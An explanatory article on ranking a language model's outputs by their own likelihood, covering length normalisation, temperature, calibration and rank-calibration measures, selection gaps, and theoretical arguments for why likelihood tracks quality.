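# Ranking a language model's outputs by their own likelihood: how well it works and why it fails outside the training data

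## What it means to rank outputs by likelihood

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of symbols and generates new sequences by drawing from those probabilities, one symbol at a time. Language models are best known as chat assistants, but they also write computer code and, with amino acids in place of words, design proteins. Ranking by likelihood means sorting a model's outputs by the probability it assigns to each, so that the top of the list can be kept without an answer key or a human judge. How well this order matches quality depends heavily on whether the outputs answer different prompts or the same one. A model's likelihoods may separate easy questions from hard ones and still be useless for choosing among five answers to one question.

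Ranking by likelihood appeals most where outputs are much easier to generate than to check. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, a model made 10,000 attempts at a single school-maths problem. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) drew 2,048 sequences per prompt from the protein model ESM3 and judged them by their computer-predicted structures, because lab work takes far longer than sampling. In 2024 Adaptyv, a company that tests proteins in the lab, ran a competition to design proteins that bind a receptor involved in cancer. Entrants submitted over 1,800 designs and Adaptyv tested 601 of them, according to *Crowdsourced Protein Design*.

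*Best-of-Evidence* (2026) proves a limit on how often a search can find the correct output without a ranking. If exactly one of K candidates is correct and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, checking q of them one at a time and then naming a winner succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/K. With 1,024 candidates and 99 checks, that limit is just under 10%. Any score that moves good candidates up the list improves on this, and the model's own probability is the most readily available score.

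Bad rankings have a price, though. Cradle's *Optimizing Cetuximab* recounts how Adaptyv ranked a field of 1,131 designs, partly by the output of a structure-prediction program and partly by an approximate likelihood from ESM2, a protein language model that had not generated them. The top 100 went to the lab on the strength of that ranking. Cradle's own ten entries placed between 322nd and 623rd, and Cradle won the competition. One case proves little, and likelihood was only part of the score. For the value of a good ranking, compare Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, where an AI agent delivered ranked lists of 30 designs per target and two outside labs tested them. Of the designs at the top of their lists, 49% bound the target, against 28% over the full lists. (That ranking rested mostly on structure-prediction scores, so it is no evidence about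 likelihood either way.)

A model already computes these probabilities when it generates text, so getting them takes no extra computation, but users can't always see them. *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical understanding, treats GPT-5 as a model whose probabilities users cannot read directly, and instead asks it which of two sentences is more likely.

### From tokens to a score

Models work in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks; in a protein model a token is typically one amino acid. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and on everything generated so far. For a prompt x and an output y of T tokens, multiplying these gives the sequence likelihood:

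$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position t. The formula is exact because each factor is conditioned on the earlier tokens. The product shrinks quickly (500 tokens with probability 0.9 each give about 10⁻²³), so in practice people use its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. It is never above zero, and values nearer zero mean a more probable output. Taking logarithms does not change the candidates' ranking.

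An output's likelihood also depends on its length. Suppose one answer has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, and another has 50 tokens, each with probability 0.95. Their likelihoods are 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122 and 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077. The raw score ranks the short answer first because the long one has 30 more tokens, even though each of the long answer's tokens is more probable.

The usual remedy is the length-normalised likelihood, which is the log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens. In the example it is −0.105 for the short answer and −0.051 for the long one, which reverses their order. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write it in exponentiated form as $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here gives back 0.9 and 0.95. Both orders are legitimate, because the raw score measures how probable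 the exact string is, while the average measures how predictable its tokens were.

Dividing by length can also overcorrect. *LBR* (2026) studied models that recommend products by generating their titles. Summed log-probabilities disadvantaged long titles, but dividing by a power of the length could favour them instead and even reduce accuracy. Accuracy was often highest with almost no normalisation, which left much of the original bias in place.

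The per-token average also favours solutions with long reasoning steps. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found this in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, where they used a small model to score worked solutions from four larger ones. The first token of a step tends to be improbable because the reasoning can branch there, and a long step has more predictable tokens to offset it in the average. In their examples, an eight-token step opens with a log-probability of −6.69 and averages −2.15, while a 67-token step opens at −5.48 and averages −0.41. They were choosing training data rather than final answers, but the average is calculated the same way for both, and it doesn't measure whether a step is correct.

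There are other ways to correct for length. For proteins, *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) reports that log-likelihood falls by about 1.96 for each extra unit of sequence length, and adds that amount back instead of dividing. Length alone explained about 75% of the variance in the score. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) compares dividing by the number of tokens with dividing by the number of characters on multiple-choice tests of common sense. Dividing by characters often worked better, though not for every training method. A claim that likelihood ranks outputs well or badly is therefore incomplete without the normalisation used.

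The sampling temperature, τ, controls how varied the candidate outputs are. The sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 0.5, two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 go from odds of 2 to 1 to odds of 4 to 1. Low temperatures therefore produce similar, individually probable candidates, while raising the temperature adds variety but also more poor outputs.

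Best-of-N means generating N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score, but papers differ in which score they use. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses a separately trained reward model, a network that predicts quality. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) uses the generating model's own sequence likelihood. The distinction matters more as N grows, because likelihood-based best-of-N then approaches the most probable output the model can produce. If that output is bad, extra samples make the choice worse.

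### Reward, regret and the oracle

Judging a ranking requires a standard from outside the model. Reward is a number that measures how good an output is by that standard, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the measured strength with which a protein binds. The oracle is the true scoring function that gives the reward. It might be a lab assay or an expert's verdict, and it is often too expensive to use on every candidate. Regret is the best achievable score minus the output's score, so lower is better. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (Chen, Stanton and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial sequence-design problems whose best score is 1, so a sequence x with score f(x) has regret 1 − f(x). Its system uses likelihood inside an optimisation loop to decide which candidates go to the oracle next.

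Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 and a model produces three candidates with rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their regrets are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. If the second candidate has the highest likelihood, choosing by likelihood gives a regret of 0.5. Of that, 0.1 was unavoidable because the best candidate had a reward of only 0.9, and the remaining 0.4 comes from not choosing that candidate.

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) makes the same split for right-or-wrong tasks by defining an oracle selector, which returns a correct candidate whenever the pool contains one. No method that only selects can exceed this selector's accuracy, and only better candidates can raise that limit. Bay and Yearick use the term "coverage" for the share of problems with at least one correct sample. In *Large Language Monkeys*, coverage came close to 100% on some tasks, while voting and reward models levelled off before 100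 samples.

For some tasks, one can use the oracle directly, such as by running code against a test suite, checking a proof in a proof assistant, or comparing a number with an answer key. Bay and Yearick argue that such tasks are the exception, and that even a test suite is a proxy for correctness, since a wrong program may pass it.

### Calibration, rank calibration and picking the winner

People who call a model's probabilities "good" may mean any of three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

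When a model is calibrated, 70% of the outputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.7 are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model that gives every output a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank anything. Raw sequence likelihood can rarely be expected to be calibrated in this sense. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, which share the probability between them, so a likelihood of 0.122 does not mean a 12% chance of being right.

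Rank calibration requires only that outputs with higher likelihood have higher average quality, whatever the scale of the likelihoods. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) define it in *Uncertainty in Language Models* and propose a rank-calibration error to measure departures from it. They prove that when outputs are simply right or wrong, any rank-calibrated score can be made calibrated by a suitable order-preserving rescaling. They also show that the sizes of the calibration error and the rank-calibration error need not be related, because for any pair of values above zero and up to one half, some confidence measure has exactly those errors. A distorted scale does not harm ranking as long as the order is preserved.

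Good rank calibration does not guarantee that likelihood picks the best candidate for a given prompt, because rank calibration is an average over all the prompts in a test. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Easy, medium and hard prompts are equally common, and each prompt gets two candidates. The table cells give the share of correct answers at each level of likelihood.

| Prompts | Likelihood 0.1 | Likelihood 0.2 | Likelihood 0.3 | Likelihood 0.4 |
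|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | – | – | 90% | 80% |
| Medium | – | 60% | 50% | – |
| Hard | 30% | 20% | – | – |
| All together | 30% | 40% | 70% | 80% |

The bottom row rises steadily, so the score is rank-calibrated. But in every row above it, the likelier candidate is the worse one. The score is therefore useful for deciding which questions to hand to a human expert, but when choosing between two answers to one question, it would be better to pick the less likely one. Real models seldom show such a clear reversal, but they do show a gap between these two uses. Zenn and Geiping found that likelihood often tracked correctness across the prompts of a benchmark, but among repeated answers to the same prompt, the correlations scattered around zero on nearly every benchmark.

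Selectors can be compared only on prompts with at least one correct and one incorrect sample, because every selector scores the same on the rest. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), which uses the model's own log-probability as a baseline for choosing among 32 samples, counts only those prompts. When a budget covers several candidates, the top of the list matters more than the rest, so *TadA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of enzyme variants, measures ranking quality in the top 10% separately from agreement over the whole ranking.

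"Confidence" can also mean the figure a chat model states when it writes "I am 80% sure". That figure is generated text, with its own sequence likelihood. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the model's probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Evidence about one therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

### Training, and two ways of leaving it behind

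A model's likelihoods are the product of its training, which usually comes in stages.

Pretraining raises the probability a model assigns to each next token across a very large body of text. The resulting likelihoods reflect how text of that kind tends to continue, whether or not the continuation is good.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same objective to a smaller set of prompts with example responses. It raises the probability of responses that resemble the examples.

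Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labelled. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, trains the model to widen the gap in log-probability between the better and worse responses, relative to the same gap under a frozen reference copy of the model.

Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model generates and raises the probability of those with high reward. The reward may come from a learned model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct.

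The open model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and its successor in *Olmo 3* (2025) both went through pretraining, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order.

The prompts and outputs in this material, with their frequencies, make up the training distribution. A model can leave it in two ways, the first of which is through an unfamiliar prompt. This may have happened when Zenn and Geiping tested Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model (one without the later training stages), on IFEval, a benchmark of explicit formatting instructions. They found that likelihood and correctness were negatively correlated. They suggest that the model may have seen few instructions of that sort, or that base models may fail to distinguish likely completions that break the rules from other likely completions.

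An output can also be unusual when the prompt is ordinary. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model to improve a given sequence, using examples that changed at most a quarter of its positions. The model sometimes changed more, and when it changed over 30% of the positions, the result had less than a 20% chance of satisfying the problem's basic constraints.

Unfamiliar prompts and strange outputs cause different problems for ranking. An unfamiliar prompt affects all of its candidates, and a user may be able to spot it before generating anything. A strange output appears among ordinary ones, and best-of-N will keep it if the model gives it too high a likelihood.

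## How a calibration curve for likelihood is built and read

A calibration curve shows whether a model's likelier outputs are better on average, and where along the likelihood scale that stops being true. It plots average quality against likelihood, so drawing one requires a test set on which the oracle has scored every output. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from the choice of outputs to include.

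### Building the curve

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the prompts, the model, the sampling temperature and the length normalisation, then generate one or more outputs per prompt.
2. Record each output's log-likelihood and its score from the oracle.
3. Sort the outputs by log-likelihood and divide them into bins.
4. Average the log-likelihoods and the scores within each bin.
5. Plot one point per bin, with log-likelihood on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis, and give each point an interval.

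Zenn and Geiping used ten bins of equal size. Their scores were all 0 or 1, so a plot of individual outputs is just two rows of dots. Only the bin averages show how accuracy changes with likelihood.

Equal-width bins, which each cover the same range of likelihood, work poorly for raw likelihoods. An output with a log-likelihood of −10 has a probability of about 0.00005, so ten equal-width bins between 0 and 1 would put it in the lowest bin, along with almost every other output that isn't very short. Binning the logarithm helps, but the bins at either end may still hold only a few outputs. Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of outputs, are never empty, but the top one may span a wide range of likelihoods.

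Using more bins shows more detail but makes the accuracy measured in each bin noisier. With 1,000 outputs in ten bins, an accuracy of 70% in one bin has a 95% interval of about ±9 percentage points. With twenty bins, the interval is about ±13 points. With only four or five bins, averaging within the top bin can hide a drop in quality among the outputs with the highest likelihood.

Those intervals are valid only if the outputs are independent, and answers to the same prompt are not, because a hard prompt makes all of them more likely to be wrong. The usual remedy is to bootstrap over prompts, which means drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping all of each prompt's outputs, and rebuilding the curve. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how much each point moves.

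If likelihood is useful, the curve rises when the vertical axis shows accuracy or reward and falls when it shows regret. A flat curve means likelihood carries no information about average quality. A curve that improves and then worsens at the right-hand end suggests that the model is overconfident in the outputs it rates most likely.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

When the score is a confidence between 0 and 1 and every output is either right or wrong, the calibration curve is called a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

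The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For n outputs in M bins, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give it as

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in bin m, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose 600 outputs have an average confidence of 0.6 and are right 60% of the time, while another 400 have an average confidence of 0.9 and are right 75% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

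Small values of ECE are hard to interpret. A perfectly calibrated model will almost never score exactly zero on a finite test, because the accuracy in each bin fluctuates and taking the absolute value counts every fluctuation, up or down, as error. If such a model gives confidences close to 0.7 and its outputs fall into 15 bins of 20 each, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.08. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) studied a version that squares the gaps and found that bootstrap intervals contain the true error less often than they should, especially for models whose true error is small. Their method corrects the bias and can test whether the data are compatible with an error of zero.

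ECE is unsuitable for sequence likelihood, however much data is available, because sequence likelihood is not a forecast of accuracy. Long solutions have likelihoods so close to zero that, if these were treated as confidences, the gap in each bin would nearly equal the bin's accuracy, and the ECE would nearly equal the model's overall accuracy. A model that got more answers right would then look worse calibrated. Normalizing by length brings the values into a more typical range, but they are still not forecasts of accuracy.

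The share of correct outputs is undefined when the reward is graded, such as a protein's binding strength or the overlap between a generated answer and a reference answer. One can count every output above a threshold as correct, but the result may then depend on the threshold.

AUROC, the most common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) computes it as an average over all such pairs, counting 1 if the correct output scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. AUROC doesn't require scores on a 0-to-1 scale, but it still depends on which outputs count as correct.

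If four answers have likelihoods of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their overlaps with the reference are 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, then counting overlaps above 0.2 as correct gives three correct answers and an AUROC of 0.67. The AUROC falls to 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 and rises to 1 with a threshold of 0.8, although the answers and their likelihoods haven't changed. Huang and colleagues found the same instability when they compared several scores for GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions. Likelihood looked worse than the other scores with a threshold below 0.2 and best with one above 0.8.

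### Rank calibration

Huang and colleagues designed rank calibration to avoid both the threshold and the 0-to-1 scale. Their starting point is the regression function, which gives the expected quality A of an output whose likelihood S has the value s:

$$\mathrm{reg}(s) = \mathbb{E}[A \mid S = s]$$

A calibration curve is an estimate of this function. If it always rises, an output in the top 10% by likelihood is also in the top 10% by expected quality. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average mismatch between those two positions:

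$$\mathrm{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_S\,\Bigl|\,P\bigl(\mathrm{reg}(S') \ge \mathrm{reg}(S)\bigr) - P\bigl(S' \ge S\bigr)\Bigr|$$

Here S′ is the likelihood of a second, independently drawn output. The first probability is the share of outputs with at least as high an expected quality, and the second is the share with at least as high a likelihood. Because both are shares, they don't depend on the units of likelihood or quality.

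In practice the regression function is unknown, so Huang and colleagues sort the outputs into equal-mass bins and compare the bins instead. For each bin, they compute the fraction of other bins whose average likelihood is at least as high, and the fraction whose average quality is at least as high. The bin's error is the absolute difference between the two fractions, and the RCE estimate is the average error over all bins.

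The regression function can also convert a rank-calibrated score into a calibrated one. When quality is 0 or 1, reg(s) is the probability that an output with likelihood s is correct. If the function always rises, replacing each s with reg(s) therefore preserves the order and yields a calibrated confidence. Conversely, any order-preserving transformation of a calibrated confidence is rank-calibrated. Order-preserving transformations cannot change the RCE, so reducing it requires a method that can reorder the outputs, such as histogram binning.

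If confidences are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8 and 70% of answers are correct at every level, the ECE is only 0.05, but the confidence is useless for ranking and the RCE is ½. A score that ranks everything in reverse order also has an RCE of ½, so a plot should always accompany the RCE.

A useless score gets ½ under the exact definition because all outputs have the same expected quality, so every comparison is a tie. Bin averages from real data seldom tie exactly, so binned estimates need a different baseline. If the qualities of 20 bins came in random order, the estimate would average 0.35.

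### Results for negative log-likelihood

Huang and colleagues tested this on questions with short answers. One of the scores they compared was negative log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, not divided by length. They measured quality with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. The table gives RCE estimates from 20 bins at temperature 1 for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-chat, a chat model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The "agreement" column refers to a score that measures how similar several sampled answers to the same question are.

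| Questions | Llama-2-chat, likelihood | Llama-2-chat, agreement | GPT-3.5, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.038 |
| SQuAD (about a supplied passage) | 0.053 | 0.179 | 0.037 |
| NQ-open (Google searches) | 0.211 | 0.035 | 0.034 |

Llama-2-chat's likelihood orders the bins almost perfectly on TriviaQA, but its error on NQ-open is ten times as large, more than half the 0.35 that a random order would give. The NQ-open questions themselves don't explain the larger error, because GPT-3.5's likelihood and the agreement between Llama-2-chat's own samples both do well on them.

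Sample size explains little of the difference. When Huang and colleagues recomputed GPT-3.5's error on TriviaQA with a fifth of the roughly 11,000 questions, it rose from 0.038 to 0.061. NQ-open has 3,600 questions, so its estimate is probably somewhat inflated, but by far too little to explain 0.21.

The choice of quality measure matters more. Replacing ROUGE-L with a similarity score from the language model BERT lowers the NQ-open error from 0.211 to 0.097. For the base version of Llama-2 on SQuAD, at temperature 0.6, the error is 0.072 with BERT similarity and 0.419 with METEOR, a score designed for judging translations. Huang and colleagues describe RCE as relatively stable across quality measures, and it often is, but the SQuAD result is a large exception. Rank calibration removes the threshold, but the choice of oracle remains as important as before.

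These results concern only separating easy questions from hard ones. Each estimate uses one sampled answer per question, so answers to the same question are never compared. The agreement score has one of the lowest errors in the table, even though it assigns a single value to each question and so cannot rank two answers to the same question.

### A good curve with a bad top

Even without that limitation, a low RCE can hide a failure at the end of the curve that selection uses. Take an invented example with four bins of equal size:

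| Likelihood | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean regret | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rank orders, is −0.8. This looks strong, since −1 would mean that regret always falls as likelihood rises. The binned RCE, which is the average error over the four bins, also looks good at 1/6, against 5/12 for a random order. The two lower bins are ranked correctly, so their errors are 0. The bin at 0.6 has one of the three other bins above it in likelihood and none in quality, so its error is 1/3. The bin at 0.8 has none above it in likelihood and one in quality, so its error is also 1/3.

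But anyone who keeps the likeliest outputs gets the bin at 0.8, which has a regret of 0.50. A random pick from all four bins has an expected regret of 0.55, so ranking by likelihood lowers the expected regret by only 0.05. Picking from the bin at 0.6 would have lowered it by 0.20. Both summary numbers weight every bin equally, and they look good mostly because of outputs that nobody would have selected.

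Another weakness of correlations across bins is that averaging removes the scatter within each bin. Suppose accuracy rises by one percentage point per bin over ten evenly spaced bins, from 45.5% to 54.5%. The Pearson correlation between the bins' likelihood and accuracy is then 1. But if likelihood carries no further information within a bin, the AUROC is only about 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Zenn and Geiping report a near-perfect binned correlation for one model on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, which shows that accuracy rises steadily with likelihood. The size of the rise has to be read from the vertical axis.

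### How the choice of outputs distorts the curve

The most common mistake is to pool the outputs of many prompts and read the result as evidence about choosing between answers to one prompt. Two prompts with three candidates each are enough to show the problem:

| Prompt | Likelihoods | Regrets | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 | 0 |
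| Both together | all six | all six | −0.94 |

Within each prompt, likelihood and regret are uncorrelated. Across all six candidates, the correlation is −0.94, entirely because the easy prompt has both higher likelihoods and lower regrets. Choosing the likeliest candidate for each prompt gives an average regret of 0.50, slightly worse than the 0.47 expected from choosing at random.

There are two ways to remove the effect of difficulty. One is to subtract each prompt's average likelihood and average quality from its candidates' values before binning. The other is to compute a correlation for each prompt and look at how those correlations are distributed, as Zenn and Geiping did with 32 samples per prompt.

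Sparse bins at the top are another source of error, because selection depends on that part of the curve. If an equal-width top bin holds eight outputs and five are correct, its accuracy is 63%, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 86%, so a dip there, or the lack of one, may be noise. Equal-mass bins make the interval narrower but may average over too many outputs. With 10,000 outputs and 20 bins, the top bin holds 500 outputs, but someone who keeps the best of 1,000 candidates needs the accuracy of roughly the top ten of those 10,000. It therefore helps to show the number of outputs in each bin and to divide the top bin further where the data allow.

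Some curves include only candidates that have already passed a likelihood filter. This happens easily when the oracle takes a lot of time or money to run. In the sequence-design system of Chen and colleagues, for example, the oracle's records contain no candidates that the model's likelihood ruled out. In the four-bin example, a filter that passed only the bins at 0.6 and 0.8 would leave a curve on which regret rises with likelihood, and the Spearman correlation would change from −0.8 to +1. Both correlations are correct for their own ranges, but the filtered curve cannot show whether the filter was any good. Testing the filter requires the oracle to score a random sample of the rejected candidates as well.

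One way temperature can distort the curve is by changing how outputs rank by probability. Zenn and Geiping point out that this can happen because the sampler rescales probabilities separately at each step. Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability. After A, one continuation has probability 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each. After B, there are two continuations, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. At temperature 1, the likeliest output begins with B (0.30, against 0.25 for the best one beginning with A). At temperature 0.5, the likeliest continuation after A rises to 0.98 and the likeliest after B to 0.69, so the output beginning with A now leads by 0.49 to 0.35. All candidates therefore need to be scored at the same temperature, normally 1, whatever temperature was used to generate them.

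Even with consistent scoring, pooling outputs sampled at different temperatures can create a trend in the curve. Chen and colleagues sampled at six temperatures between 0.6 and 1.6 to keep their candidates varied. Low temperatures tend to produce likelier outputs, so if they also produce better ones, the pooled curve will slope upward even when likelihood doesn't predict quality at any single temperature. The curve could just as easily slope downward. When Zenn and Geiping changed the settings of various sampling methods, the outputs nearly always became more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Plotting a separate curve for each temperature avoids the problem.

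A model produces its most probable outputs most often, so duplicates collect at the top of the curve. If 40 of 100 samples for a prompt are the same string, the top bin may contain 40 copies of one observation. Its average is then the score of a single output, and a confidence interval that treats the copies as independent is far too narrow. When the curve is used for selection, each distinct output should count once per prompt, since keeping the same candidate twice gains nothing. Duplicates should be included only when the aim is to describe the average sample.

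### The gap to oracle selection

One response to the problem at the top is a measure that gives high-ranked outputs more weight. The prediction-rejection ratio does this. As *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* defines it, one ranks the outputs by confidence, computes the accuracy of the top r for every r from 1 to n, and averages the results. The ratio places that average on a scale where random order gives 0 and an oracle's order gives 1:

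$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{rank}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Each AUC is the average for one of the three orders. The measure also works with graded scores. For example, *MADE* (2026), a benchmark of reports about faulty medical devices, uses the overlap between predicted and true labels instead of accuracy. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) mentions that some researchers have reported artefacts when the average includes cut-offs that discard more than half the outputs.

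The ratio still describes the whole list. If the four bins from the earlier example are four candidates for one prompt, with quality equal to 1 minus regret, the ratio is a respectable 0.63. But if only one candidate is kept, choosing it by likelihood improves on a random pick by 0.05 out of a possible 0.20, or 25%.

The measure closest to actual use is the avoidable part of the regret, which is the regret of the likeliest candidate minus that of the best candidate in the same pool. Averaged over n prompts, it is

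$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\,r(\hat{y}_i) - \min_{j} r(y_{ij})\Bigr]$$

Here r is regret, $y_{ij}$ is candidate j for prompt i, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the most likely of that prompt's candidates. Differences in difficulty between prompts cannot inflate the gap, because it compares only candidates for the same prompt. Computing the gap requires no bins or threshold, but the oracle must score every candidate, which may limit the test to a few dozen prompts when each score takes a lab experiment.

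A gap is hard to interpret without the gap that random choice would leave. In the two-prompt example, the best candidates have an average regret of 0.40, so selection by likelihood leaves a gap of 0.10 and random choice leaves a gap of 0.07. Likelihood does worse than random choice here, which cannot be seen from the pooled correlation of −0.94. Chen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for their designed sequences and found that selecting by likelihood often gave high-scoring candidates but missed the highest-scoring ones.

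The gap also depends on the number of candidates, N, so a gap that is small with 4 candidates may be large with 400. As the pool grows, the oracle's choice can only improve, while selection by likelihood moves towards the model's most probable output. The gap is therefore best reported for several values of N.

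## Why likelihood should track quality, and where the argument stops

Pretraining does not teach a language model to grade its own answers, but there are two reasons to expect its likelihoods to track quality. First, a model that learns to imitate mostly good text will give good text more probability. This mainly helps to separate easy prompts from hard ones. Second, if a model is trained on rewards, likelihood should rise with reward because the training aims for that. This helps to rank several answers to one prompt.

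### Imitating mostly good text

Pretraining and SFT minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(y | x) over the training examples. Suppose a prompt appears many times in the data, followed by answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. The model therefore learns to match the frequencies in the data, so if people write the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, the right answer gets the highest likelihood.

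Most prompts don't recur, though. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* that training sets for text generation usually contain a single target for each prompt. The model learns to give plausible targets a high probability but gets no direct evidence about which of two plausible answers is better, so its ranking of them comes from generalisation.

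Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a result that makes part of the imitation argument exact. They turn likelihood into a test of validity by counting every output above a certain probability as valid and the rest as errors. Half of their test cases are valid examples from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly from all plausible ones. If the training data contain no errors, then

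$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own outputs that are wrong, err with the subscript "test" is the share of cases that the likelihood test misclassifies, and V and E are the sets of valid outputs and errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. They use the inequality to explain why models produce falsehoods, but it also limits how often the likelihood test can be wrong, given the model's own error rate. If a model is wrong in 10% of its outputs and the last two terms are negligible, the likelihood test misclassifies at most 5% of cases.

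This is weaker support for ranking by likelihood than it sounds, because the errors in the test are mostly ones that the model would never generate. The errors among a model's own samples are ones to which it gives a fairly high probability, and the inequality does not guarantee anything about those. For example, if someone's birthday never appears in the training data, a well-calibrated model would spread its probability over all 365 dates, so likelihood could not pick out the right one. The low probability of even the best guess would still mark the question as hard.

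### Calibration over classes of meaning

A model's probability for an answer is split among the many ways of wording it, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, add up the probabilities of all the strings that mean the same thing. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong to one class. The model's semantic confidence is the total probability of its most probable class. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy, so that the top class is right for 70% of the questions with a semantic confidence of 70%.

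Their argument that pretraining should produce this property begins with a model that lacks it. Suppose the top class is right only 60% of the time on questions where the model gives it a probability of 0.7. On those questions, multiplying the probability of every string in the top class by 6/7, and that of every other string by 4/3, lowers the top class's probability to 0.6 and raises the rest to 0.4. The wordings within each class keep their relative probabilities.

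For the 60% of questions whose reference answer is in the top class, the loss rises by ln(7/6), or about 0.154. For the other 40%, it falls by ln(4/3), or about 0.288. The average change is 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.023, so the reweighted model has a lower loss. Effective training should already have found such a simple improvement.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds in both directions. For any way of grouping strings into classes, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no reweighting of this type lowers its loss. Such a reweighting multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by one factor, which may depend only on that class's probability, and then renormalises. The proof uses the slope of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the factor. At a factor of 1, the slope at each confidence level equals confidence minus accuracy, which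 is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 in the example. If the slope is positive, a smaller factor would lower the loss. If it is zero at every level, the model is calibrated, and no reweighting can improve the loss because the loss is convex.

Training may not find this reweighting, because a model generates one token at a time and cannot rescale whole strings directly. To make "Paris" answers less probable, it has to lower the probability of a first token such as "It's" according to how often answers that start that way end in Paris. This is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how its own answers will divide among the classes, though it doesn't need to know which class is right. It can probably make this prediction for a question about a capital city, but for a long maths problem it may be unable to predict its final answer until it has done the working.

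Only the equivalence between calibration and loss has a full proof. The argument assumes that pretraining removes every improvement that is easy to learn. This assumption is fairly weak, since it doesn't require the model to be optimal overall. The argument also links a model's ability to predict its own answer class with how easily it can learn the reweighting. Here Nakkiran and colleagues prove a weaker statement, that a small circuit can compute the reweighted token probabilities from those predictions. The case for the whole mechanism therefore depends on experiments.

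### Tests on base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems (GSM8K, at school level, and OpenMathInstruct, mostly at competition level) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the semantic confidence. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or chain-of-thought (written reasoning before the answer).

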